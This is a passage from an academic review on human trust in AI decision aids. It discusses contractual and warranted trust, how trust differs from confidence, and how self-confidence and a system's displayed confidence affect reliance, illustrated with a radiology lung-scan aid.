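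The view that trusting a machine means trusting the people behind it fits some cases less well. Nguyen points out that a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is thinking about the wear on that rope, not the manufacturer's intentions. A radiologist could consider the supplier honest and the hospital careful, yet doubt the circles the aid draws on scans from an ageing machine. Nguyen also argues that the builders of machine learning systems often don't understand how these systems work. This second objection seems weaker, because a company can be to blame for selling something it doesn't understand.

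*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust in an AI model from trust in its developer. When people trust a model because they trust its developer, the paper describes this as trust between people by proxy and excludes it from its account of trust in AI.

### The psychologists' reply

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that trust in AI may be a conceptual mistake, but argue that whether people treat AI as something they can trust is a separate question. They think the evidence suggests that people do. For example, people apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in computers. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants thought it made sense to talk of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. These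 comparisons may be weak, since few people need the moon to perform a task. A rope would be a stricter comparison, because it is useful but has no intentions.

Psychologists who follow Lee and See define trust by what the user expects the system to do for her, and this expectation can shape her decisions whether or not the system has a will. Everett and colleagues add that people form moral expectations of AI, such as that it be sincere, and that these don't require it to be a moral agent. They note that although autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, people strongly disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

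The psychologists' reply is compatible with Ryan's argument. People may trust an aid, and their trust may be misplaced to the extent that they believe the aid has goodwill towards them. A radiologist who expects only that the aid will find most tumours doesn't believe this, so Ryan can object to her use of the word "trust" but not to her expectation.

### Contractual trust

Jacovi and colleagues adopt Hawley's idea that trust involves a commitment, but don't require the machine to make one. They use "contract" to mean any useful behaviour that the user counts on the AI to deliver, whether someone has stated it or she only assumes it. An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts vulnerability to its actions. She must perceive some risk for this to count as trust.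 Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

They apply this account only to systems to which users attribute intent, and call dependence on other automation "reliance". This restriction is awkward because nothing in the contract concerns intent. Two radiologists may both expect an aid to find nine tumours in ten and stand to lose the same if it doesn't. But if one thinks of it as a clever assistant and the other as ordinary software, only the first would trust it under this account.

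Contracts make trust more specific. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model whose yes-or-no decisions are right only half the time. Nobody should trust it to be right in general. But if it scores applicants for credit, and an explanation shows that it is more accurate for some groups than for others, a loan officer can anticipate where it will be right and trust it there. The contract also includes the context, since a medical model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones.

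A user may also assume a contract that the aid's makers never offered. If the radiologist treats an unmarked scan as evidence that the ribs are intact, she is trusting the lung aid to detect rib damage, which its makers may never have designed it to do.

### Warranted trust and luck

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the AI can do would change the user's trust. They say this can happen when the user understands how the AI reasons and finds its reasoning sound, or when she learns how well it performs on cases like those she will give it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its high-quality interface.

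Trust can be warranted and still be disappointed. Suppose the lung aid found 90 of 100 tumours when the hospital tested it on scans like the radiologist's. She therefore trusts it to find about nine in ten, and would have trusted it less if it had found 60. If the aid then leaves a tumour unmarked and she overlooks it too, the outcome is terrible, but her trust was still warranted because it was based on the aid's performance in a relevant test. If each tumour has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping the aid, the chance that it misses at least one of the next ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single miss is therefore consistent with a contract to find nine in ten. It would breach a contract to find every tumour, but the test gave her no reason to expect that.

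A colleague at another hospital trusts a different aid because its display is elegant. He has seen no test results and would have trusted a poor model behind the same display just as much. The aid happens to be excellent, finding 95 tumours in 100, and in his first month it marks every tumour he encounters. His trust is unwarranted, and he has been lucky. (It may become warranted as he gains experience, if what he sees of the aid's performance begins to govern how much he trusts it.)

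Jacovi et al. say that other researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but the colleague's case shows that trust can be calibrated without being warranted. If the display leads him to guess correctly that the aid finds 95 tumours in 100, his trust matches its capability, even though that capability had no influence on his guess. A study that compared his trust with the aid's accuracy only once would not detect this.

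Jacovi and colleagues propose detecting such cases by measuring trust, changing what the model can really do, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, object that this would be hard to do in a controlled way outside the laboratory, and that trust may change in steps rather than in proportion. The timing of the second measurement also matters. If someone secretly made the lung aid worse this morning, the radiologist's trust would be the same at lunchtime because it rests on an earlier test. Her trust would look as unwarranted as her colleague's unless the researchers waited until she had seen new results.

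Frame and colleagues would rather know whether acting on a recommendation led to a better outcome. A hospital needs to know this too, but if it judged by outcomes in only a few cases, the lucky colleague would score better than the radiologist.

### What the dispute changes for research

Much of the empirical work would remain valid even if Ryan were right. Dzindolet and colleagues' counts of errors, for instance, don't depend on whether an aid can betray anyone. Researchers could rename the attitude "expected helpfulness" and keep their data. Ryan's term, "reliance", would probably be a poor choice because human factors researchers already use it for behaviour.

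The dispute matters more for questionnaires. If a radiologist agrees with the statement "The aid has my interests at heart", Ryan would say that she is mistaken about software, but she may only be expressing her opinion of the company. Adding her answer to a rating of the aid's accuracy gives a total that is hard to interpret. Separate questions about the aid, its maker and the hospital would remove some of the ambiguity. To apply Nguyen's account, researchers would also need to find out whether she still questions the aid's output, which she could do even if she rated its accuracy highly.

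Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the companies that develop and use it. This is partly a claim about how people react to a word, which an experiment could test. Researchers might describe the same harmful error to two groups, calling the system "trustworthy" to one and "reliable" to the other, and compare how much each group blames the manufacturer. The result wouldn't settle how much blame the manufacturer deserves.

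## Confidence in a system and how it differs from trust

People often say they have confidence in a machine when they could just as well say they trust it. Earle (2009), in *Trust, Confidence, and the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, observes that most discussions of the crisis used the two words interchangeably and defined neither. Several researchers have tried to distinguish them, but their definitions differ, so the same radiologist may have only confidence in her aid under one definition but trust it under another.

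### Choosing despite a risk

The sociologist Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, describes both confidence and trust as expectations that may end in disappointment. Confidence is the normal case. People go for a Sunday walk, for example, without expecting a car to leave the road and hit them. They disregard the danger because it is rare and because they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust involves a decision. Parents who hire a babysitter could stay at home, but they go out knowing that the babysitter may turn out to be bad.

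The difference affects whom people blame afterwards. The injured walker blames the driver, whereas the parents may regret their own choice. Luhmann thinks trust is possible only where a bad outcome would cause such regret and where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise the person would simply calculate that the action was worth taking. The distinction doesn't depend on how likely the bad outcome is.

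Confidence can turn into trust if people come to see that they have a choice. Luhmann suggests that elections can do this for confidence in politicians, at least among voters whose party wins, but the trust reverts to confidence if people decide that voting changes nothing. A hospital could give its radiologists a choice by adding an off switch to its lung aid. As long as every scan arrives with circles on it, a radiologist can't choose whether to have the aid. Once she can turn it off, leaving it on becomes her own decision and something she could regret, even though the aid's accuracy hasn't changed.

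Luhmann also expects losing trust and losing confidence to have different effects. People who lack trust withdraw from the activity, for example by not seeking early treatment, while people who lack confidence feel alienated but often can't withdraw. *Trust and confidence in food safety* similarly says that people whose confidence is disappointed can only complain, because they have no alternative. If this holds for decision aids, radiologists who think badly of an optional aid will switch it off, while those who think badly of a compulsory one will complain but keep using it. The hospital would therefore learn little about their opinion of a compulsory aid from the number of scans it processed.

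This account needs adapting before it fits software. Luhmann mostly has in mind large social systems, such as the economy or the law, and he contrasts confidence in them with trust in particular partners. He notes that someone can have a low opinion of a bureaucracy and still have a careful, considerate doctor who works for it. A radiologist could likewise be pessimistic about AI in medicine but happy with the aid she uses for lung scans. Luhmann also concedes that whether an attitude counts as trust or confidence depends partly on how people see their situation. A patient can regard a visit to the doctor as a risky choice, which involves trust, or as unavoidable, which involves confidence in the medical system. Two radiologists who use the same aid in the same way may therefore differ only in whether they think they have a choice, which an observer can't see.

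Seligman (2001), in *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, defines confidence as what people have when they know what to expect, and trust as what they need when they don't. In his view, people who claim to trust their doctor really have confidence in the doctor's abilities and in the system that awarded the doctor's degree. Baier, the philosopher who distinguished trust from mere reliance, wrote that she trusted her plumber. Seligman replies that she had confidence in him, because both of them knew that she could refuse to pay or complain to the neighbours. She would have needed trust if she had left her baby with him.

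Under Seligman's definition, even a thoroughly tested aid can call for trust as well as confidence. A radiologist who knows that the aid misses one tumour in ten can have confidence in its results over a year, because she can predict them. But she can't predict whether it has missed a tumour on the scan in front of her, so relying on it for that scan requires trust.

### Past performance and shared values

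Researchers who study public responses to technological risks have distinguished confidence from trust by what each is based on. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003), confidence comes from judging someone's performance, while trust comes from judging that the person shares one's values and would therefore act as one would oneself. Both make people more willing to cooperate.

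Siegrist and colleagues tested the model in a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents about electromagnetic fields. Cooperation meant, for example, accepting such fields in one's neighbourhood. The researchers used structural equation modelling, in which they specify how unobserved quantities affect one another and then check whether the correlations among the answers fit. According to *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, the model explained the data very well after minor modifications, and both trust and confidence affected cooperation.

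This is reasonable support for the model, but the modified model needs testing on a new sample, because changes that researchers make after seeing how well a model fits will usually improve the fit to those particular answers. A survey at one point in time also can't establish the direction of the effects. People who already accept the fields for another reason, such as wanting better phone reception, might then credit those responsible with good values and a good record.

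Seligman would disagree with the model about what shared values produce. He describes having confidence in a man who, as a boy, played stickball on the same street as him, because their shared codes of conduct make the man's actions predictable. Siegrist and colleagues would call this trust. The two accounts therefore place the same evidence on opposite sides of the boundary between confidence and trust.

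A decision aid has no values of its own, but its makers must make choices that reflect theirs. Suppose they set the lung aid to circle only shadows that are very likely to be tumours, so that radiologists waste little time on false alarms. A radiologist who would rather dismiss ten false alarms than miss one faint tumour disagrees with that choice, even if the aid performs exactly as promised. Under the 2003 model, she has confidence in the aid's performance but doesn't trust its makers.

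If automation researchers adopted the distinction between trust and confidence in Siegrist and colleagues' model, they would have to relabel many of their results on trust as results on confidence. For example, Muir and Moray found that operators' ratings of trust in a pump depended mainly on how competent they thought it was, and judgments of competence count as confidence in that model.

### Certainty about a prediction

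Muir herself used "confidence" differently, to mean the level of certainty that people may attach to a prediction. In a 1994 passage that Adams (2005) quotes in *Trust vs. Confidence*, a paper for the Canadian defence department, she calls confidence "a qualifier" of the prediction and says it is not synonymous with trust.

Confidence in Muir's sense doesn't have to be favourable. A radiologist may be 99 per cent certain that an aid will circle a patient's old rib fracture by mistake, so she is highly confident in her prediction but expects the aid to fail. With a new aid, she might expect good results but have little confidence in that prediction. In the other senses described so far, having confidence in an aid means thinking well of it. A researcher who asks "How confident are you about what the aid will do?" may therefore get a high rating from someone who thinks the aid is useless.

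Adams builds a broader contrast on this idea. A confidence judgement concerns one specific event and draws on how often such events have happened before. A trust judgement also draws on feelings and beliefs about intentions, forms part of a general impression, and arises only when something is at stake. In Adams's example, estimating whether someone will arrive at a scheduled meeting on time is a confidence judgement. Expecting a friend to turn up punctually is a trust judgement, because one's own enjoyment depends on it and one thinks about what sort of person the friend is.

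However, the example changes both how much is at stake and how well we know the person. To find out which of these matters, we would need cases that separate them, such as a stranger on whom a job interview depends. A radiologist who gets a new aid for urgent cases is in roughly that position, since she has a lot to lose and hardly any general impression of the aid to go on.

### Cases that separate the accounts

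Vereschak and colleagues speak of confidence rather than trust when nobody stands to lose anything, as in their example of the mild illness. This account is simpler than the others, but it differs from them in three cases that matter for decision aids.

| Case | Luhmann | Siegrist and colleagues | Vereschak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor thinks well of the aid and follows it on a dangerous case without considering an alternative | Confidence | Depends on why she thinks well of it | Trust |
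| A user knows the aid's long and excellent record but has no view of its maker's aims | Trust, if she sees using it as a risky choice | Confidence | Trust, if she has something to lose |
| A laboratory participant expects the aid to be right but has nothing to lose | Not trust | Depends on why she expects it to be right | Confidence |

The answer "trust" for the doctor needs a qualification. In an example from Vereschak and colleagues, a patient starts to look into alternatives when their illness becomes more serious, and following the doctor's advice after that suggests trust. Vereschak and colleagues seem to assume that vulnerable people will notice their vulnerability and think harder. The doctor in the table hasn't done so. She is also less vulnerable than her patient, who may not know that the hospital uses an aid.

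Luhmann's criteria can conflict in the doctor's case too. She considered no alternative, which makes her attitude confidence. But if the patient dies, she may well blame herself for not looking more closely, and he treats self-blame as the mark of trust. He could answer that the death made her see a choice she hadn't seen before. That seems plausible, and it means that a doctor may tell accident investigators about a decision she never made.

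Nguyen, who defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, would probably say that this doctor trusts the aid more completely than a colleague who weighs every recommendation does. On Luhmann's account, only the colleague trusts the aid.

On Lee and See's definition, the user with the long record can trust the aid because of its good performance alone, since performance is one of the three bases of trust. On the 2003 model she can't, however long the record. The 2003 model's distinction has some basis, because knowing the maker's aims does add something that a record leaves out. Suppose the user learns that the maker earns a fee for every follow-up test. She has no reason to revise her opinion of the aid's past accuracy, but she might reasonably worry that the next software update will circle more healthy tissue.

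The laboratory participant is hard to place in Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. She has nothing to regret, so she doesn't trust the aid in his sense. If she carefully compares its answer with her own, she doesn't have confidence in it either, because his sense of confidence excludes weighing alternatives. She is then making an ordinary calculation. Muir's sense of confidence applies to her as easily as to the doctor, because anyone can be more or less certain of a prediction.

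From here on, "confidence in the system" means a favourable expectation of the system's performance, held without a sense of being at risk or of choosing among alternatives. This definition combines parts of Luhmann's and Vereschak and colleagues' accounts, and it depends on what the person perceives. A doctor who is unaware that she is vulnerable fits both this definition and Lee and See's definition of trust. To describe her case properly, a researcher would have to report both what she stood to lose and whether she was aware of it.

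### Whether the difference is only verbal

Many researchers use "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably. Madsen and Gregor, who published a questionnaire on trust in computers in 2000, define trust as the extent to which a user is "confident in, and willing to act on the ..." an intelligent aid's advice and decisions. Three of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed use this definition. Trust questionnaires also commonly include a statement that the respondent is confident in the system. If agreeing with that statement raises a person's trust score, researchers can't use the questionnaire to show that trust and confidence differ.

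Those who defend the distinction don't apply it consistently either. Adams works with a definition of trust that includes "positive confident expectations". Vereschak and colleagues say that three definitions in their survey, including Madsen and Gregor's, describe confidence because they leave out vulnerability, but they classify six of the 11 definitions as including positive expectations and an attitude but no vulnerability. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024) refers to "competence-based trust", which would be confidence in the 2003 model. People sometimes choose between the words for reasons unrelated to the construct. Adams reports that people in the military sometimes prefer "confidence" because "trust" sounds too "touchy feely".

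A researcher can't tell from the word a study uses which construct it measured, but trust and confidence may still be different constructs. Even Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire covers more than a forecast of performance. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a summary of the questionnaire, describes both cognitive and affective components and calls the affective ones the strongest indicators of trust, though it also notes that nobody had yet reported a full validation. People's feelings about an aid may well be distinct from how often they expect it to be right, whichever of the two we call trust.

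### Evidence for two constructs

To show that trust and confidence are separate constructs, researchers would need to measure each separately and find an event that changes one much more than the other. Under the 2003 model, learning about the maker's aims should mainly affect trust, and learning about the aid's errors should mainly affect confidence. To test Luhmann's account, an experimenter could let half the participants decline the aid, then make it fail and ask everyone whom they blame.

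The account of Vereschak and colleagues is harder to test because it may not describe two psychological constructs. Someone on the shore may believe that the ice on a lake will hold her. Stepping onto it makes her vulnerable, but her belief could stay the same. If a favourable expectation becomes trust merely because the stakes have risen, trust and confidence are one attitude in two situations. They would be two constructs only if being at risk also changed something in the person, such as how she feels about the aid or how willing she is to depend on it.

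*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports the experiment that came closest to testing the 2003 model directly. 152 students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and travelling by bus. Each student received advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. The experimenters generated the advice by adding random error to the correct figure, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent for the better source and 20 per cent for the worse one. They also showed a photograph of an adviser from each source, with the adviser's answers to five statements that the student had already answered, such as "money matters more than most things". The experimenters chose these answers so that the adviser's values either matched or contradicted the student's.

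The students learned the correct figure after each of the first 16 estimates, then made 16 more without feedback. Twyman and colleagues measured trust by asking for ratings and by calculating how close the later estimates were to each source's advice. They expressed both on a scale where 0.5 meant equal trust in the two sources. Trust in the better source averaged 0.55 to 0.57 in the ratings and 0.58 to 0.61 in the estimates. It was higher when that source's adviser shared the student's values, and when the adviser was of the same sex and age group as the student. The effects of accuracy and values did not interact.

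Twyman and colleagues conclude that their findings support the model. The experiment improves on the survey because the researchers controlled both the record and the values, and could therefore show that each had an effect. But both affected the same ratings and the same estimates. Two factors can each affect a single attitude, and their effects may simply add up, so the result is what we would expect if trust were one attitude with two grounds. Twyman and colleagues themselves describe the two routes as kinds of trust.

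In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) asked 146 participants to judge whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from one simulated AI that was right 90 per cent of the time and another that was right 60 per cent. After each tweet, participants separately rated their trust in the AI and their confidence. Those who reported more trust answered faster and moved the mouse along a shorter path. The results for confidence were similar, but neither rating explained much of the variation in mouse movements.

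Dechant and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own decisions, so this result doesn't show whether trust in a system and confidence in it are one construct. They took the distinction between trust and confidence from Vereschak and colleagues, whose example is a patient's confidence in a doctor's suggestion, not in the patient's own decision. A participant who is sure that a tweet is offensive will be confident and quick whatever she thinks of the AI.

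Sun and colleagues' survey of generative AI offers some indirect support for the 2003 model, since answers about competence grouped separately from answers about benevolence and integrity, though the groups were correlated. The survey was not designed to compare situations with and without risk. None of these studies measured both trust and confidence in a system while varying what people stood to lose. Siegrist, who helped develop the model, later gave an article the subtitle "The Difficulties in Distinguishing the Two Concepts in Research" (Siegrist (2010), *Trust and Confidence*).

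There is better evidence that favourable expectations of a system have two sources, past performance and shared values, than that confidence and trust are separate attitudes. Distinguishing the sources is still useful to a hospital, because publishing the lung aid's error rates might do little to reassure radiologists who object to how its makers balance missed tumours against false alarms.

### Experiments without stakes

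Students who label scans with an automated aid for a fixed fee, and have nothing to lose, can still provide useful data. Researchers can test whether the students' forecasts of the aid's accuracy match its real accuracy, how quickly the forecasts change after an error, and how certain the students are of them. But researchers should report the results as confidence or expected accuracy rather than trust.

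Such results don't show what the same people would do with a patient's life at stake, or even whether they would rely on the aid more or less. A radiologist might check the aid more carefully when a mistake would be terrible, or she might rely on it more because she is afraid of missing something on her own. Under the 2003 model, the lack of stakes is less of a problem because participants can recognise shared values without risking anything, but an experimenter would have to tell them something about the values of the aid's makers.

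Payments can create a modest risk. Suppose that a participant can either skip a case for free or accept the aid's answer, which earns her 10 cents if it is right and costs her one euro if it is wrong. Accepting pays off on average only if the aid is right more than ten times in eleven. She has an alternative, and her possible loss is greater than her possible gain, so the arrangement meets both Luhmann's conditions and those of Vereschak and colleagues if losing a euro would make her regret her choice. Losing a euro is still much less serious than missing a tumour, and Vereschak and colleagues suggest that future research examine how far virtual outcomes can replace real ones.

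The same payments would allow a test of whether trust and confidence differ. One group would make these choices for money and another for points of no value, with the same aid and feedback. Both groups would estimate the aid's accuracy and say how willing they were to depend on it. If the paid group gave the same estimates but was less willing to depend on the aid, the risk would have changed something other than expected performance. If the groups didn't differ on either question, researchers would have less reason to treat trust and confidence as separate constructs, although a loss of one euro might have been too small to matter.

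## The user's self-confidence and the system's stated confidence

Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the aid. Stated confidence is the probability or certainty that the system attaches to its output. Both differ from confidence in the system, and a change in either can affect how often a person accepts the aid's output without changing their opinion of the aid. For example, a radiologist may accept more of the lung aid's circles this month than last because she missed a tumour and began to doubt her own ability to find them, or because the supplier started printing a probability beside each circle.

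### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) asked the operators of their simulated pasteurisation plant to rate two things: their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and worked by hand when it didn't. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation in which this work began, describes a time-series model that combines the two ratings with each operator's individual bias. Slightly simplified, and leaving out random error, the rule is

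*A*(*t*) = *φ* × *A*(*t* − 1) + *β* × [*T*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)] + *b*

where *A*(*t*) is the share of the work that the person leaves to the automation in period *t*, *T* is trust and *S* is self-confidence. The term with *φ* represents inertia, since people tend to go on doing what they did in the previous period. *β* is the weight of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and *b* is the person's standing bias towards or against automation.

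Suppose two doctors, Clara and David, both rate their trust in an aid as 7 out of 10. Clara rates her self-confidence as 5 and David rates his as 9, so trust minus self-confidence is +2 for her and −2 for him. If *φ* is 0.5, *β* is 5 percentage points and *b* is 25 percentage points (all invented figures), Clara will eventually leave 70 per cent of her cases to the aid, because 0.5 × 70 + 5 × 2 + 25 = 70, and David will leave 30 per cent. A hospital that looked only at how much they used the aid would probably conclude that Clara trusts it more.

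Suppose that David makes a bad mistake and his self-confidence falls to 5, while his trust stays at 7. His use of the aid rises to 50 per cent in the next period, then to 60, then to 65, and approaches Clara's 70. A colleague with Clara's ratings but a dislike of delegating (*b* = 15) would settle at 50 per cent.

This model explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance, but that figure includes the contributions of inertia and bias. Operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control, so a model that only predicted that they would stay in their current mode would already have done quite well. In a further experiment, Lee found that the model still described operators' behaviour when the plant had different faults. The biases also matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so part of the bias is arguably dispositional trust, the kind that people bring to any machine.

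The subtraction also assumes that the two ratings share a scale. A 7 for trust and a 7 for self-confidence needn't mean that the person expects the machine to do as well as she would. This matters less when researchers follow one operator over time, because a change in the difference still indicates that the operator's trust has shifted relative to her self-confidence.

David has good reason to prefer his own judgment if he is right 90 per cent of the time and the aid is right 85 per cent of the time. If he is right only 75 per cent of the time, relying on his own judgment means neglecting a useful aid, even though his trust in the aid may be perfectly calibrated. Showing him its error rate again may not help. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* calls this an appraisal error, in which someone misjudges the value of the automated or the manual option.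 People can also fail to notice that they have a choice, or knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Better-calibrated ratings wouldn't prevent either error.

### A test with better and worse aids

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the rule on a decision aid. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of vertical bars in a picture whether each product was intact or faulty. Half the products were faulty. When the students had the aid, a red bar labeled "Sort out" or a green bar labeled "Pass" appeared one second after the picture. Students gained points for correct decisions and lost points for errors, and the points counted as tickets in a lottery.

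One aid was right 90 per cent of the time, whichever colour it showed, and the other 70 per cent. Wiczorek and Meyer adjusted the pictures so that an unaided student would fall between the two. They expressed performance as sensitivity, *d*′, which measures how well someone tells faulty products from intact ones:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty products that the person rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact products they reject. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The better aid had a *d*′ of 2.6, the worse one 1.05, and the students working alone averaged 1.79.

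Each student first worked alone for 60 trials and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 5. They then practised with one of the aids, rated their trust in it on a matching scale, and used it for 200 more trials. Everyone was told the right answers during practice, but only half received feedback afterwards.

| | Rating before the main task | *d*′ without feedback | *d*′ with feedback |
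|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | Self-confidence 3.48 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Student with better aid | Trust 3.35 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Student with worse aid | Trust 2.53 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

The students with the worse aid clearly trusted it less than they trusted themselves, but they still followed it to some extent and did worse than they had done alone. This suggests that people do not simply use whichever source they rate higher. Students with the better aid trusted it about as much as themselves, although it was much more accurate than they were. Without feedback, they did not do reliably better with the aid than they had done alone. Even with feedback, they did worse than they would have by copying all its answers.

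Feedback made students follow both aids more closely, but it did not change how much they reported trusting them. Average trust in the better aid after the main task was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, and the analysis showed no effect. Wiczorek and Meyer nevertheless write in their abstract that feedback increased trust.

Students' self-confidence was unrelated to how far they followed either the green or the red bar. Their trust in the aid had a correlation of .31 with how far they followed the green bar, but no significant correlation with how far they followed the red one. The green-bar correlation may be weak evidence about individual students, because it combines users of both aids. Students who had the better aid trusted it more and also followed it more, which would produce a positive correlation even if trust made no difference among users of the same aid.

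Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results don't support the rule. The all-or-nothing version does look wrong. Lee and Moray's graded version fits the results better, because it allows someone like David to leave 30 per cent of his cases to an aid that he trusts less than himself. The missing correlation with self-confidence is harder to reconcile with the graded version, but the test was not very sensitive. Every student had the same task and the same practice, so their self-confidence may not have varied enough for a correlation to show, and a single question on a five-point scale is a rough measure. The experiment also compared different people, whereas Lee and Moray followed the same operators as their ratings changed.

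Students may also have had good reason to consult the worse aid. If its errors were independent of theirs, a student who was right 81 per cent of the time could have reached about 84 per cent by leaning slightly towards the aid's answer in doubtful cases. Listening to the aid therefore doesn't by itself explain why their accuracy fell. They may have looked less carefully once they had help. They may also have been tired, since the aided trials always came last, and no group did 200 trials without an aid for comparison.

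Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a colleague. People give it some say because someone has introduced it as an assistant, but they also want to contribute something themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier work on advice between people, in which experts accepted about a fifth of the advice they got from novices, while novices accepted no more than 40 per cent of the advice they were offered. Treating the aid as a colleague would explain why students used a bad aid too much and a good one too little, but the experiment did not test this. A future study could tell some participants that the aid is responsible for the decision and others that they are, and see whether the pattern changes.

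### Task difficulty

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a dissertation that Wickens co-supervised, Patton (2023) found more support for the rule in three experiments on optional automation. In a simulated warehouse, participants with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder changed neither how much they used it nor their self-confidence. One would expect this if difficulty affects use mainly by lowering people's self-confidence.

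In the second experiment, the task was to detect hostile ships, at four levels of difficulty. This time, use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Trust and self-confidence were again related to use, but Patton collected those ratings only at the end, so they could not show whether self-confidence had fallen as the task got harder. In the third experiment, which used the same task, perceived workload and the change in the difference between trust and self-confidence were both related to use. Workload, which Lee and See listed among the influences on reliance, may therefore matter separately from self-confidence.

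Patton distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can choose to use, which may explain part of the disagreement with Wiczorek and Meyer. The pasteuriser's operators had to decide who would control a pump, which meant comparing the machine with themselves in some way. The students in Tel Aviv saw the aid's answer on every trial and could give it a little weight while still making the decision themselves. If this is right, trust minus self-confidence should predict whether a doctor asks for a recommendation better than it predicts what she does with one she already has. No experiment described here compared these two decisions directly. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, considered only the decision whether to use automation, and modelled how an operator's preference for automatic or manual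 control evolves over a series of choices.

### Calibrating self-confidence

If poorly calibrated self-confidence leads people to use aids badly, correcting it should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested this in three studies in which people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured calibration by grouping each person's predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. Suppose someone makes ten predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets seven right, and ten with 60 per cent confidence and gets six right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the average error is 10 points.

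In the first study, 94 participants made a prediction, stated their confidence in it, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Those with poorly calibrated self-confidence made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of .40) and when it was wrong (.34). Ma and colleagues call the first kind of error under-reliance and the second over-reliance. But both kinds include errors that people would have made without any aid, as do Dzindolet and colleagues' scores for disuse and misuse. Participants who were bad at the task could have produced both correlations, since they would probably overestimate their accuracy and make more errors of each kind.

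The second study, which did not involve AI, tested three ways to improve calibration. Asking people why their prediction might be wrong improved calibration, as did showing them how their past confidence compared with their results, but inviting them to bet on their predictions did not. Participants who received no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups did.

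In the third study, 57 participants first went through a feedback session and 60 did not. Both groups then worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. The feedback group had better-calibrated self-confidence and made more accurate final decisions. When participants in this group disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer, their own or the AI's, that had been given with higher confidence. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong.

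However, the feedback session also gave that group 20 extra practice cases with the correct answers. They were right 78 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions, already better than the AI's 75 per cent, and their final decisions were not significantly more accurate than their initial ones. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice. Their tendency to side with the more confident party is better evidence that calibration changed how they used the advice, but it also led them to make more errors than the other group when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

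Ma and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we can't tell whether it stayed the same. To find out, researchers could give both groups equal practice, tell only one group how accurate its members had been, and ask everyone to rate the aid before and after.

### What a displayed probability can do

A system's stated confidence can be calibrated in the same way as a person's. If the lung aid is well calibrated and prints "80 per cent" beside a hundred circles, about eighty of them will contain a tumour. A radiologist who believes these figures will act quickly on a circle marked 95 per cent and look harder at one marked 55. She may trust the aid equally in both cases, and she gives the second circle less weight because she believes the figure next to it.

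Discounting an aid's low-confidence advice improves a user's decisions only if her own judgment is more accurate. Suppose an aid judges 60 per cent of faint shadows on scans correctly and gives that figure as its confidence. If the user judges 75 per cent of them correctly, she will do better by relying on her own judgment. But if faint shadows are hard for her too and she judges only 55 per cent correctly, she would do better to follow the aid, despite its low stated confidence.

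Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran into this problem in an early experiment with 72 online workers. Their participants also predicted incomes. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and the model's, earning a five-cent bonus if their final answer was correct and losing two cents if it was wrong. Some saw an accurate statement of how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

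Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often, mostly in cases where that confidence was above 80 per cent. Without the display, participants followed the model about equally often whatever its confidence. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the model's answer. But final decisions were no more accurate with the display than without it.

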